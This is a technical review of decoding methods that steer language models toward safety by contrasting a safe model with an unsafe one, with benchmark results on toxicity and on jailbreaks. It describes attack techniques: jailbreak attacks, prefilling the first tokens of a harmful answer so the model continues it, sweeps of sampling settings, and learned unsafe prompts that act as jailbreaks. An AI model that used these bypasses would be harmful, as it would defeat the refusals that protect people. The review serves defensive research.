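The method clips values to between 0 and 1, then rescales them to add up to 1. It considers only tokens on the target model's top-p list, with p set to 0.9. Niu and colleagues chose this form because it did better in their initial experiments, for which they give no figures.

DetoxiGen can rule out a token on a fairly small disagreement between the models, whereas the log-ratio formula can only make it less likely. The right-hand side of DetoxiGen's formula equals $P(v)$ multiplied by $1 + \alpha - \alpha P^-(v)/P(v)$. At $\alpha = 5$, the value used in DetoxiGen, this multiplier can never exceed 6, so an extreme ratio cannot raise an unlikely token's probability very far. But the multiplier reaches zero as soon as the unsafe model gives a token 1.2 times its probability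 under the target model. In the running example, "her" has exactly that ratio, 0.6 against 0.5, and the steered probabilities are 0, 0.8 and 0.2.

DetoxiGen and DExperts seem to be about equally good at removing toxicity, although Niu and colleagues conclude that DetoxiGen, their own method, is clearly better. On 10,000 harmless prompts, they report that GPT-2 Large had an average maximum toxicity of 0.254, a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.5 with DetoxiGen, compared with 0.314, 0.128 and 32.4 with DExperts. The toxicity comparison is weaker than it looks because their figures for DExperts and plain GPT-2 match those that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, before further changes to Perspective API. When Niu and colleagues scored unsteered GPT-2 Large themselves, on 1,000 validation prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.400 rather than the published 0.520. Measured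 against each method's own baseline, DetoxiGen cut toxicity probability by about 71 per cent and DExperts by 75 per cent, while DetoxiGen cut maximum toxicity by 49 per cent and DExperts by 40 per cent.

DetoxiGen has no safe model trained on comments to cancel the style of a comment section, so it steers away from that style as well as from toxicity. Differences in model size don't cancel either. GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 0.124 when Niu and colleagues put the prefix on GPT-2 XL itself, but 0.230 when they put it on the smallest GPT-2. In DExperts, where the safe and unsafe models are the same size as each other, the smallest pair steered GPT-2 Large as well as the largest pair did. The size effect was weaker for Llama 2, a newer family of models from Meta. The 70-billion-parameter version's toxicity probability fell from 0.276 to 0.157 whether the prefix was on that version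 or on the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Two opposite system prompts

Chat models can play both parts without any training. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. In ROSE, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run one model twice on every request, once with a prompt that asks for safe and honest answers and once with a "reverse" prompt that asks for the opposite. If $z^s$ and $z^r$ are the two sets of logits, the steered logit is

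$$z' = z^s - \alpha z^r$$

This is equivalent to the unsafe-only formula with the safely prompted model as the target. ROSE always takes the most likely token, so scaling all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which token it picks. The corresponding strength is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2.3 for $\alpha = 0.7$. Zhong and colleagues got their best results at $\alpha = 0.5$ for written answers and $\alpha = 0.7$ for multiple-choice questions. Performance dropped at $\alpha = 1.1$, where the weights no longer add up to a positive number.

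ROSE's largest gain was for Alpaca-13B, which had instruction training but no dedicated safety training. Its score on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions, rose from 60.3 to 74.3 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge. The reverse prompt on its own lowered the score to 26.4 per cent. In general, ROSE helped more when the reverse prompt alone lowered the score more. The exact wording of the reverse prompt mattered little, and on another model ROSE beat ordinary decoding with each of eight paraphrases.

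But a reverse prompt made of random words also raised the score on CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour. Alpaca-7B scored 68.8 per cent with ordinary decoding, 71.7 with random words and 72.5 with the proper reverse prompt. Most of the gain on that test must therefore come from amplifying the effect of the safe prompt, since random words contain no instruction to cause harm. On SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, random words gave no benefit, and contrasting with no system prompt lowered accuracy in English from 60.2 to 55.1 per cent.

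A related method, Self-CD, compares the model's predictions with and without a safety prompt. According to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), it uses the difference to correct what its developers call over-attention, and is meant to make answers more helpful and less harmful.

Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, or ACD, replaces the hand-written prompts with learned ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, had ChatGPT write 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. A Llama 2 model tuned without safety examples answered each request three times, under a safe prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt. ChatGPT then marked which of the 600 answers were refusals. From these answers, the method learns two prompts made of vectors, as in DetoxiGen. The safe prompt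 minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{refused}}[\log P(y_t)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}[\log(1 - P(y_t))] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\log P(y_t)]$$

where $y_t$ is the next token of an example answer and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over one group of examples. The first term makes refusals of harmful requests more likely, the second makes compliant answers to them less likely, and the third preserves normal answers to harmless requests. The unsafe prompt has the opposite aim for harmful requests but the same third term. On harmless requests, the two prompts should therefore produce similar predictions, leaving little to subtract. Learning both takes a few minutes of computing per model. ACD then uses the ROSE formula with $\alpha = 0.5$.

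Zhang and colleagues tested seven models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests from each of five test sets, including AdvBench and HarmfulQA. ChatGPT judged whether each response was harmless, and refusals always counted as harmless. On average, 71.4 per cent of responses were harmless with an ordinary safe prompt, and 92.4 per cent were harmless with ACD. Contrasting the safe prompt with no prompt gave 85.4 per cent, so about two thirds of the improvement required neither learned prompts nor an unsafe prompt.

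Models with weak safety training gained the most from ACD. The Llama 2 model trained without safety examples went from 50 to 92 per cent harmless responses, while Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, already above 92 per cent, gained about five points each. The official chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 responded harmlessly to at least 98 per cent of requests without ACD, so they could gain two points at most.

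To find out which prompt matters more, Zhang and colleagues replaced one or the other. The shares of harmless responses for the weakly trained Llama 2 model were:

| Prompt kept | Prompt subtracted | AdvBench | Malicious Instruct | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written safe | Nothing | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Learned safe | Learned unsafe | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Learned safe | None (model without a prompt) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
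| Hand-written safe | Learned unsafe | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| None (model without a prompt) | Learned unsafe | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The last row shows that steering with an unsafe model alone can work poorly. This Llama 2 model tends to comply with harmful requests when it has no safe prompt, so its predictions differ too little from those of the unsafe version. Subtracting a toxic model from GPT-2 worked much better because most of what GPT-2 writes after a harmless prompt is already harmless. Subtraction works only if the target model already assigns a high probability to a safe alternative.

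The learned prompts don't seem to depend on one model's wording. In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024), the longer first version of the paper, ACD learned its prompts from answers by three different models, and 90 to 100 per cent of responses were harmless in every case. Whether the prompts keep working after a developer updates the model is an open question.

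The evidence for steering by prompts comes mostly from small models. The ROSE and ACD experiments used no model above 20 billion parameters. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 training-free methods, including ROSE and Self-CD, and found that about half had not been tested on medium-sized or large models. The study also tested eight methods on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Those that act on the output brought modest gains in safety, usually with little loss of usefulness. These gains are smaller than the best results for ROSE and ACD, but they are probably a better guide to what a developer should expect.

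### A model before and after safety training

In the last option, the safe model is one that has had safety training and the unsafe model is the same model without it, so the developer doesn't have to make a model unsafe on purpose. SafeDecoding pairs the target model with a safety-tuned copy of itself, while SecDecoding uses the difference between two smaller models.

The two models are closely matched because they share their architecture and nearly all of their training. If the additional training consisted only of refusals, the contrast between them is mostly about refusing. But when developers compare a finished chat model with the base model it was trained from, the contrast also includes everything else the chat model learned, such as following instructions and writing in the tone of an assistant, and steering amplifies those habits too.

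The difference is also uneven over the length of a reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with and without this training. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the two versions is about 1.8 in the early tokens and falls to about 0.5 later, so contrasting them gives a much weaker steering signal after the opening words.

A pair of this kind also depends on how good the safety training was. On the weakly trained Llama 2 model, SafeDecoding produced harmless responses to 80 per cent of AdvBench requests and 69 per cent of HarmfulQA requests, compared with 96 and 95 per cent for ACD. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned copy of such a weak model cannot become safe enough to provide a strong contrast. This was a hard test for SafeDecoding, which is meant to defend models that already have safety training. Still, if both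 models answer a harmful request in the same way, their log-ratio can't be used to detect that the answer is dangerous. Using a deliberately unsafe model makes such agreement less likely.

### The hazard of keeping an unsafe model

Most of these methods require a developer to deliberately build something that produces harmful text and run it alongside the product. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a dual-use risk, since someone could reverse the same arithmetic to generate hateful text. Xu and colleagues give a similar warning about self-detoxification, and they decided against human evaluation partly to spare annotators the toxic output.

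How dangerous the unsafe model is depends on what it can do. A small GPT-2 trained on abusive comments can write little besides abuse, and anyone with the comments could make another in minutes. A prefix or learned prompt on a shared model is more dangerous, because the unsafe version has all the abilities of the target model. The 2024 version of the ACD paper describes the learned unsafe prompt as a jailbreak in its own right. The prompt is also a very small file, which makes it easier to copy than a whole model, although a thief would need access to the model it belongs to and a way to feed that model vectors instead of words.

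Sharing one model's weights saves memory but makes the unsafe version more capable. If the target model is powerful, a separate pair of small models is the more cautious choice. A model from before safety training adds the least new risk if its developer has already published it, but an unpublished one needs the same protection as any other unsafe model.

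## How much does it reduce toxic text?

In the first large test of steering with a safe and an unsafe model, GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation for 52 per cent of prompts without steering and 13 per cent with it. When other researchers tried the method on other models and prompts, the reduction ranged from about a tenth to more than four fifths.

### The DExperts experiment

In 2021, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) at a strength of 2. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Diversity in the table is the number of distinct three-word sequences in a prompt's continuations divided by the length of those continuations, so a lower figure means more repetition.

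| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, unsafe model only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
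| DExperts, medium pair | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Even with the large pair, about 1,280 of the 10,000 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Any single continuation is much less likely to be toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, toxicity probabilities of 0.520 and 0.128 would mean that 2.9 and 0.5 per cent of single continuations were toxic.

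Steering also raised perplexity by about a quarter. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because the reference model, GPT-2 XL, was trained on the same web pages as the target model and assigns lower probability to text unlike GPT-2's usual output. Further training on clean text raised perplexity almost as much but left the toxicity probability nearly three times as high as steering did.

GeDi more than doubled the perplexity. Liu and colleagues ran it with a penalty on repeated words and the recommended exponent of 30, which steers the model very strongly. These settings may account for much of the increase. Subtracting only an unsafe model reduced toxicity more than GeDi did, but the 25 continuations of a prompt repeated each other more.

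Oddly, PPLM made practically no difference here, although Gehman and colleagues had found it quite effective a year earlier in an easier test. Poor tuning is one possible reason. Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier for the larger model, and because the method is so slow, they chose its settings using just twenty prompts.

### Human raters and GPT-3

Liu and colleagues also had people compare DExperts with unsteered GPT-2, PPLM, further training and GeDi. They used 120 of the prompts, with two pairs of continuations per prompt for each alternative, or 960 pairs in total. Three crowdworkers judged each pair for toxicity, fluency and relevance to the prompt. They picked DExperts as the less toxic more often than any of the four alternatives, and they found it as fluent as unsteered GPT-2, so the rise in perplexity was apparently too small for readers to notice.

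Raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 per cent more often than they judged it more toxic. A small margin is to be expected, because each pair contained one random continuation from each model, and GPT-2's continuations of harmless prompts are nearly always harmless too. The human test is therefore good evidence that DExperts reduces toxicity, but weaker evidence of how much.

Liu and colleagues also steered Ada, a small version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered only through its online service. The service returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they steered and sampled among those. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about as far as for GPT-2, though they reported no fluency scores for this test. The method evidently needs the target model's output probabilities but not its parameters. It also needs the models to share a vocabulary,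 as GPT-2 and GPT-3 do.

### Steering strength and model size

Liu and colleagues varied the steering strength from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 prompts. As it increased, toxicity fell and perplexity rose smoothly. In their film-review experiment, they tested strengths up to 3.4 and chose 3.2 because, beyond that point, sentiment changed less and less for the same loss of fluency. The worked example in the section on the arithmetic showed the same diminishing returns.

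A smooth curve makes it easy to choose a strength for one model, but the same strength can affect another model very differently. Lu and colleagues, who used unsafe-only DExperts as a baseline for UniDetox, tried a strength of 1.8 on two models that started with a perplexity of about 17. Perplexity rose to 69 for GPT-2 XL but only to 26 for OPT-6.7B.

The size of the safe and unsafe models made surprisingly little difference to toxicity. The small pair, whose models each have 124 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as GPT-2 Large, reached a slightly lower toxicity probability than the large pair. This is probably because GPT-2 Large supplies the candidate words and keeps the sentence coherent, so the pair only has to detect which candidates lean towards abuse. A few words of context are often enough for that. The subtraction also cancels errors that the two small models share, though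 not completely, since perplexity was 38 with the small pair and 32 with the large one.

The larger models helped somewhat when the prompt favoured the opposite of the intended tone. Liu and colleagues tried to steer GPT-2 towards positive text on prompts that it had continued negatively all 25 times. The small pair made 32 per cent of continuations positive and the large pair 36 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent for either pair on neutral prompts. Subtracting the negative model alone, without a positive model, gave 4 per cent. The 2021 paper tested toxicity only on non-toxic prompts, so it doesn't show what happens when the text is already abusive.

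### Later tests of the same method

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original safe and unsafe models, steering the smallest GPT-2 at a strength of 1.5 and sampling one continuation per prompt. For non-toxic prompts, steering reduced the share of continuations scoring 0.5 or more from 4.2 per cent to zero. This broadly agrees with the 2021 result, which implies about one toxic continuation in 200, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

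*DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added toxic prompts, testing DExperts on GPT-2 Large with 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts. Toxicity probability fell from 0.567 to 0.089, a larger cut than in the original experiment, but perplexity rose from 27 to 74. When the prompt is abusive, steering probably has to move the text much further from what GPT-2 would have written. The paper's own method, DeStein, instead adds a vector to the model's internal activations. It reduced toxicity probability to 0.061, with a perplexity of 38. In a comparison on 100 prompts, DeStein's text won against DExperts' text 79 per cent of the time with GPT-4 as judge. With Gemini as judge, DeStein won 63 per cent of the time and DExperts 21 per cent, and the rest were ties.

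Li and colleagues also tested Dekoninck and colleagues' model arithmetic on larger untuned models. It lowered toxicity probability from 0.550 to 0.390 on Llama 2 7B, from 0.661 to 0.468 on OPT-6.7B and from 0.500 to 0.330 on MPT-7B. These cuts of roughly a third are much smaller than what DExperts achieved on GPT-2.

The UniDetox experiments support the same conclusion. For each target model, Lu and colleagues trained an unsafe copy on 25,150 examples of hate speech and subtracted it, without using a safe model. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Some are harmless and others are hateful, but the hateful ones mostly avoid slurs. Lu and colleagues scored the text mainly with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and then again with Perspective API. The table shows toxicity probability for prompts about disability, which they had excluded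 from the unsafe model's training data.

| Target model | Strength | Detoxify, unsteered | Detoxify, steered | Perspective, unsteered | Perspective, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The strengths differ because Lu and colleagues tuned DExperts separately for each model, allowing perplexity to be at most 10 per cent higher than the highest they had seen with UniDetox. Under this limit, the strength for GPT-2 XL was 0.1, a twentieth of what Liu and colleagues used, so the small effect there is unsurprising. The best result was for Falcon-7B, where perplexity rose from 11 to 29. On Llama 2, perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 9.9, and toxicity fell less. DExperts might well have done better with a safe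 model and a looser limit, but the limit is reasonable if the quality of the text matters.

UniDetox, which fine-tunes the target model on text generated by contrasting GPT-2 XL with its toxic copy, lowered the Detoxify figure to between 0.17 and 0.27 on all four models. It beat DExperts on every model except Falcon-7B. But it also reduced variety and knowledge. On Llama 2, diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.27, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 41.7 to 36.3 per cent. With DExperts, diversity was 0.41 and MMLU accuracy was 39.7 per cent.

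As a control, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary GPT-2 text, generated without any contrast. This lowered OPT-6.7B's toxicity probability to 0.59, further than DExperts did. Some of the measured benefit of any method may therefore come just from moving the model away from the prompt's subject and towards the bland style of web articles.

The weakest result for DExperts comes from Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. They sampled three continuations at a temperature of 0.1 for each of the 1,199 "challenging" prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which are especially likely to draw toxic text. On GPT-2 Large, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation only from 0.639 to 0.562, while GeDi reduced it to 0.250 and DeStein to 0.062.

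Perplexity in this test rose only from 4.13 to 4.18, so DExperts can hardly have changed the text. The low temperature is a plausible reason. A temperature of 0.1 multiplies the gaps between logits by ten, and the effect of steering depends on whether the software does this before or after it adds the contrast between the two models. In the earlier example, the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.5 and "his" 0.3. If the software applies the temperature first, "her" becomes 165 times as likely as "his", and a steering strength of 2 reduces this only to about ten times. If it adds the contrast first, the model will practically always choose "his". Either way, steering at a low temperature matters only when it changes which token is most likely. Saglam and Kalogerias give a similar explanation for the failure of SASA, another decoding method, in the same test.

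### When a classifier defines success

Almost all of these numbers come from a classifier, and the classifier is often closely related to the method being tested. DExperts was trained on comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels, and Jigsaw's own Perspective API then scored its output. A good score shows that the method steers away from text this kind of classifier recognises as toxic. The scores have some value, since people agreed with them in the 2021 comparison, but they are weak evidence about abuse that neither the labels nor the classifier cover.

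The shared origin can't explain the whole result. Liu and colleagues also tested further training on clean text, which they selected with Perspective API itself, keeping the least toxic 2 per cent of a large web corpus. That method still reduced toxicity far less than DExperts.

TIDE, the method that Saglam and Kalogerias propose, uses Perspective API both to guide its search and to test the result. It makes small random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt, scores the resulting continuations, and moves the vectors in the direction that lowers the score. It stops when the score drops below 0.5. The final test counts continuations that score above 0.5, so TIDE's result of 0.003 on GPT-2 Large mostly shows that the search worked.

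Saglam and Kalogerias also measured toxicity with Detoxify. They compared TIDE with RAD, which adjusts each candidate token according to a small trained reward model, at a setting where the two methods had similar perplexity. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 25 per cent lower than RAD's when measured with Perspective API (0.156 against 0.209), but only 6 per cent lower with Detoxify (0.114 against 0.121). On Qwen3-4B, TIDE's toxicity was much lower than RAD's with both classifiers, so its advantage isn't purely an artefact of the choice of classifier.

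There is a similar overlap in *Detoxification for LLM*, where Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a toxic model to rewrite hateful training data and then train other models on the result. They choose among several rewrites partly by Detoxify score, and they use Detoxify again to measure the trained models' toxicity. On GPT-2 XL, toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18. This test is fairer than TIDE's main one because Detoxify scores the trained models' output rather than the rewrites it helped select, but any kind of toxicity it misses during selection would also be missed in the evaluation.

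The choice of classifier can also change which method scores better. Lu and colleagues tested Llama 2 on ToxiGen prompts about the groups covered in training. One classifier gave a toxicity probability of 0.45 for DExperts and 0.47 for LM-Steer, a method that alters word vectors. Perspective API reversed the order, giving 0.26 for DExperts and 0.19 for LM-Steer. Small differences are therefore weak evidence that one method is better, but a fall from 0.520 to 0.128 would be hard to attribute to the choice of classifier.

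Veiled hostility is a harder problem. Surana and colleagues also tested DExperts on ToxiGen prompts, and Perspective API rated 98.5 per cent of the continuations as safe. They interpret the drop from 100 per cent as evidence that the method is brittle. A more serious worry is that the classifier may have missed hateful text among the 98.5 per cent, because toxicity classifiers do worse on hatred expressed in polite language. Liu and colleagues also warn that these classifiers tend to overrate toxicity in text that merely mentions a minority.

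### From half-sentences to chat models

Newer models that lack safety training still produce toxic text. On the challenging prompts, Saglam and Kalogerias measured toxic rates of 0.617 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.588 for Gemma 2 2B, close to GPT-2 Large's 0.639. Qwen3-4B had a lower rate of 0.295. They didn't test DExperts on these models because each would have needed a new pair of safe and unsafe models. RAD, which is easier to transfer, lowered Llama 3.1's rate to 0.098, while perplexity rose from 3.5 to 5.2. This shows that steering during decoding can work on models of this generation.

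Other recent work still uses Llama 2, which was released in 2023. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (2025) uses variants of the 7-billion-parameter model, including a medical and a financial one. *DSCD* (2025), which proposes a decoding method that can be combined with SafeDecoding, includes the chat version of Llama 2 but not Llama 3. Most of the evidence on how DExperts-style pairs of safe and unsafe models affect toxic text therefore comes from models several generations old.

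Steering can reduce toxicity even in a model that has already had chat training, at least when it has to continue statements like ToxiGen's prompts about disability. On those prompts, Lu and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 0.49 for the untuned Llama 2 7B and 0.26 for its chat version. Meta's chat training thus reduced toxicity more than unsafe-only steering, which brought the untuned model to 0.35. Steering the chat version lowered its toxicity probability further, to below 0.2, and barely changed its MMLU accuracy, but roughly doubled its perplexity.

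Chat models can also be steered with a safety prompt, which takes less compute. When Lu and colleagues put an instruction to be respectful and safe before the prompts, the untuned Llama 2 became no less toxic, since a model without instruction training is unlikely to follow it. The ROSE and ACD experiments started from safety prompts that chat models do follow to some extent. A method that greatly reduces toxicity compared with an untuned model may add much less to a chat model with a good system prompt.

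The tests' biggest limitation is that they measure only rudeness, in about 20 tokens of text. Calm, accurate instructions for something dangerous would pass, and a refusal would score no better than any other polite sentence.

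## For how many words must steering act to stop a chat model answering harmful requests?

Steering the first two tokens is often enough when the chat model writes the whole reply, because the opening words largely determine whether it refuses. But if someone else has already written the start of a harmful answer, steering two tokens does almost nothing. The steering then has to continue throughout the reply, using a safe and an unsafe model whose predictions still differ partway through.

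### Why the opening words matter

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave chat models the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

Starting a reply with a refusal makes even a model without safety training much less likely to give a harmful answer. The untuned Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When Qi and colleagues began each reply with "I cannot" and let the model finish it, the figure fell to 16.4 per cent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" to 2.1 per cent. A refusal is rarely followed by compliance, and a model can learn this pattern from ordinary web pages. Safety training can therefore make a model look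 safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

Current training methods seem to make chat models safer mainly by changing the first few tokens of their answers. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their untuned versions on ready-made harmful answers, and found that the KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment. In an extreme case, training could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero but leave every later token certain once the first is there. The model would never begin the answer, but it would finish it for anyone who supplied the first token.

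Qi and colleagues blame the examples that models learn from. People who write model replies for training have no reason to start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after a different opening. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that training also adjusts the model more strongly for early tokens than for late ones, because early tokens influence every later prediction.

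### How SafeDecoding steers two tokens

SafeDecoding (2024) uses this pattern. The target model also serves as the unsafe model, and the safe model is a copy of it with a little extra training. To make the copy, Xu and colleagues sampled two replies from the target model to each of 36 harmful requests from 18 categories. They used GPT-4 to select the clear refusals, at most 72 examples, and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on them. The training took less than a minute per model.

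Xu and colleagues used refusals from the target model itself instead of public data sets because, according to earlier research they cite, training on public data sets often shifts the first tokens of a reply considerably. The two models would then share few likely tokens, and steering might pick one that makes no sense in the sentence.

At each steered position, SafeDecoding first draws up a list of candidates. It takes the k most likely tokens from each model and raises k until the two lists have at least five tokens in common. Only the shared tokens remain. Each of them then gets the score

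$$P(v) + \alpha\,\bigl(P^+(v) - P(v)\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the target model's probability, $P^+$ is the safe copy's, and $\alpha$ is 3. After two tokens the steering stops, and the target model writes the rest of the reply alone, always choosing its most likely token.

This formula works with probabilities, not logits, so a score can be negative. Suppose an attack has made "Sure" the most likely first word, while refusals usually start with "I" or "As". The probabilities below are invented.

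| | "Sure" | "I" | "As" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe copy | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score, $\alpha = 3$ | −1.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Negative scores set to 0, then rescaled | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Softmax of the scores | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

For "Sure", the score is 0.8 + 3 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −1.3. The scores already add up to 1, so dividing them by their total leaves −1.3, which isn't a probability. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalise the scores. Wang and colleagues, who describe the method in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, suggest a softmax.

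The choice of normalisation has a large effect if the method samples, but none if it always takes the token with the highest score. If both models gave one token a probability of 1, that token would score 1 and the other four candidates would score 0. With a softmax, sampling would then choose it only 40 per cent of the time. Setting negative scores to zero avoids this problem.

At a strength of 3, the score equals $3P^+ - 2P$, so for a given probability under the safe copy, a token scores lower the more likely it is under the target model. If the target model gives "The" and "A" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the safe copy gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the scores are 0.3 and 0.6. "A" scores higher although both models give "The" a higher probability. The method therefore relies on the two models giving very similar probabilities on harmless requests, and stopping after two tokens limits the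 damage when they don't.

Xu and colleagues steered only the start of each reply because steering the whole reply could make it overcautious and slow. In their tests on Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama, steering beyond the first two tokens made little further difference to safety.

### What two tokens achieve

Xu and colleagues tested five models of about 7 billion parameters on plain harmful requests and on six kinds of attack. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. Its plain requests come from HEx-PHI, and its averages weight the six attacks equally.

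| Target model | Plain requests, unsteered | Plain requests, steered | Attacks, unsteered average | Attacks, steered average | Most successful attack, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 17 | 1 | 83 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 2 chat | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Guanaco | 37 | 1 | 85 | 9 | 18 |
| Falcon | 55 | 16 | 82 | 6 | 12 |
| Dolphin | 89 | 51 | 92 | 56 | 100 |

The result for Vicuna is impressive. Llama 2 had less to gain because it already resisted most of the attacks. Dolphin is an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, and more than half of the attacks on it still succeeded with steering. The method depends on the model already being fairly likely to refuse, and Xu and colleagues had to give Dolphin a special system prompt to collect examples of refusals.

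Most of the protection comes from the safe copy. When the safe copy alone generated Vicuna's replies, four of the attacks succeeded between 0 and 18 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 4 per cent for SafeDecoding. But the copy also refuses many harmless requests, so there is good reason to use it for only two tokens.

One safe model can steer several target models, which saves some training. Xu and colleagues trained a version of Vicuna on refusals from various models and used it to steer Llama 2 and Guanaco. Against the four attacks they tried, it protected both models about as well as safe copies of those models did.

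Sampling weakens the defence slightly. More attacks on Vicuna succeeded as Xu and colleagues raised p in top-p sampling, because the model still sometimes sampled the compliant openings that steering had made less likely. Models without steering are much more vulnerable to sampling. Qi and colleagues obtained harmful answers to 54.9 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests by trying many sampling settings on the Llama 2 chat model.

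The success rates in the table come from keyword matching, which looks for the same phrases that SafeDecoding makes more likely, so they need to be checked another way. Wang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found that SafeDecoding cut the success rates of three attacks on Vicuna from 58–86 per cent to 0–4 per cent, which confirms that the large improvement on Vicuna is real.

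Keyword matching still misses responses in which the model first refuses and then complies, which nothing prevents once a two-token method stops steering. There were 31 such responses out of 250, or 12 per cent. Xu and colleagues call such cases rare and give an example in which Guanaco apologises, says that it cannot write the requested story, then offers a general overview and begins to write it. For this type of attack on Guanaco, keyword matching gave a success rate of 2 per cent, but GPT-4 rated the replies 2.54 on average for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The corresponding rating for Vicuna was 1.08.

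### When the answer has already begun

An attacker who can write the start of a model's reply can bypass the refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this on the Llama 2 chat model by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The model continued harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases after 5 tokens and 57.0 per cent after 40.

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with SafeDecoding, which did not provide an effective defence. With 20 supplied tokens, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B was 34.2 per cent without steering and 34.6 per cent with it, a difference of one response in 330. On Vicuna, it was 68.8 per cent in both cases. On Llama 2 13B, the rate with steering fell from 32.4 to 30.6 per cent for 20 supplied tokens but rose from 27.9 to 30.3 per cent for 40.

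The two steered tokens now fall in the middle of a harmful sentence instead of at the start of the reply. The safe copy was trained only on refusals that begin with the first word, so it probably continues the sentence much as the target model does, and the difference between them is close to zero. If so, steering more tokens with the same copy would not help much, and the method would need a safe model that stops partway through a harmful answer.

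Such a model is fairly easy to train. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal. In half the training cases they put between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway through. They added ordinary requests with the model's own answers to preserve its other behaviour. The success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer fell to between 2.8 and 4.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues steer Llama 2 7B with a small model trained this way, which lowers the rate for 20 supplied tokens to about 6 per cent.

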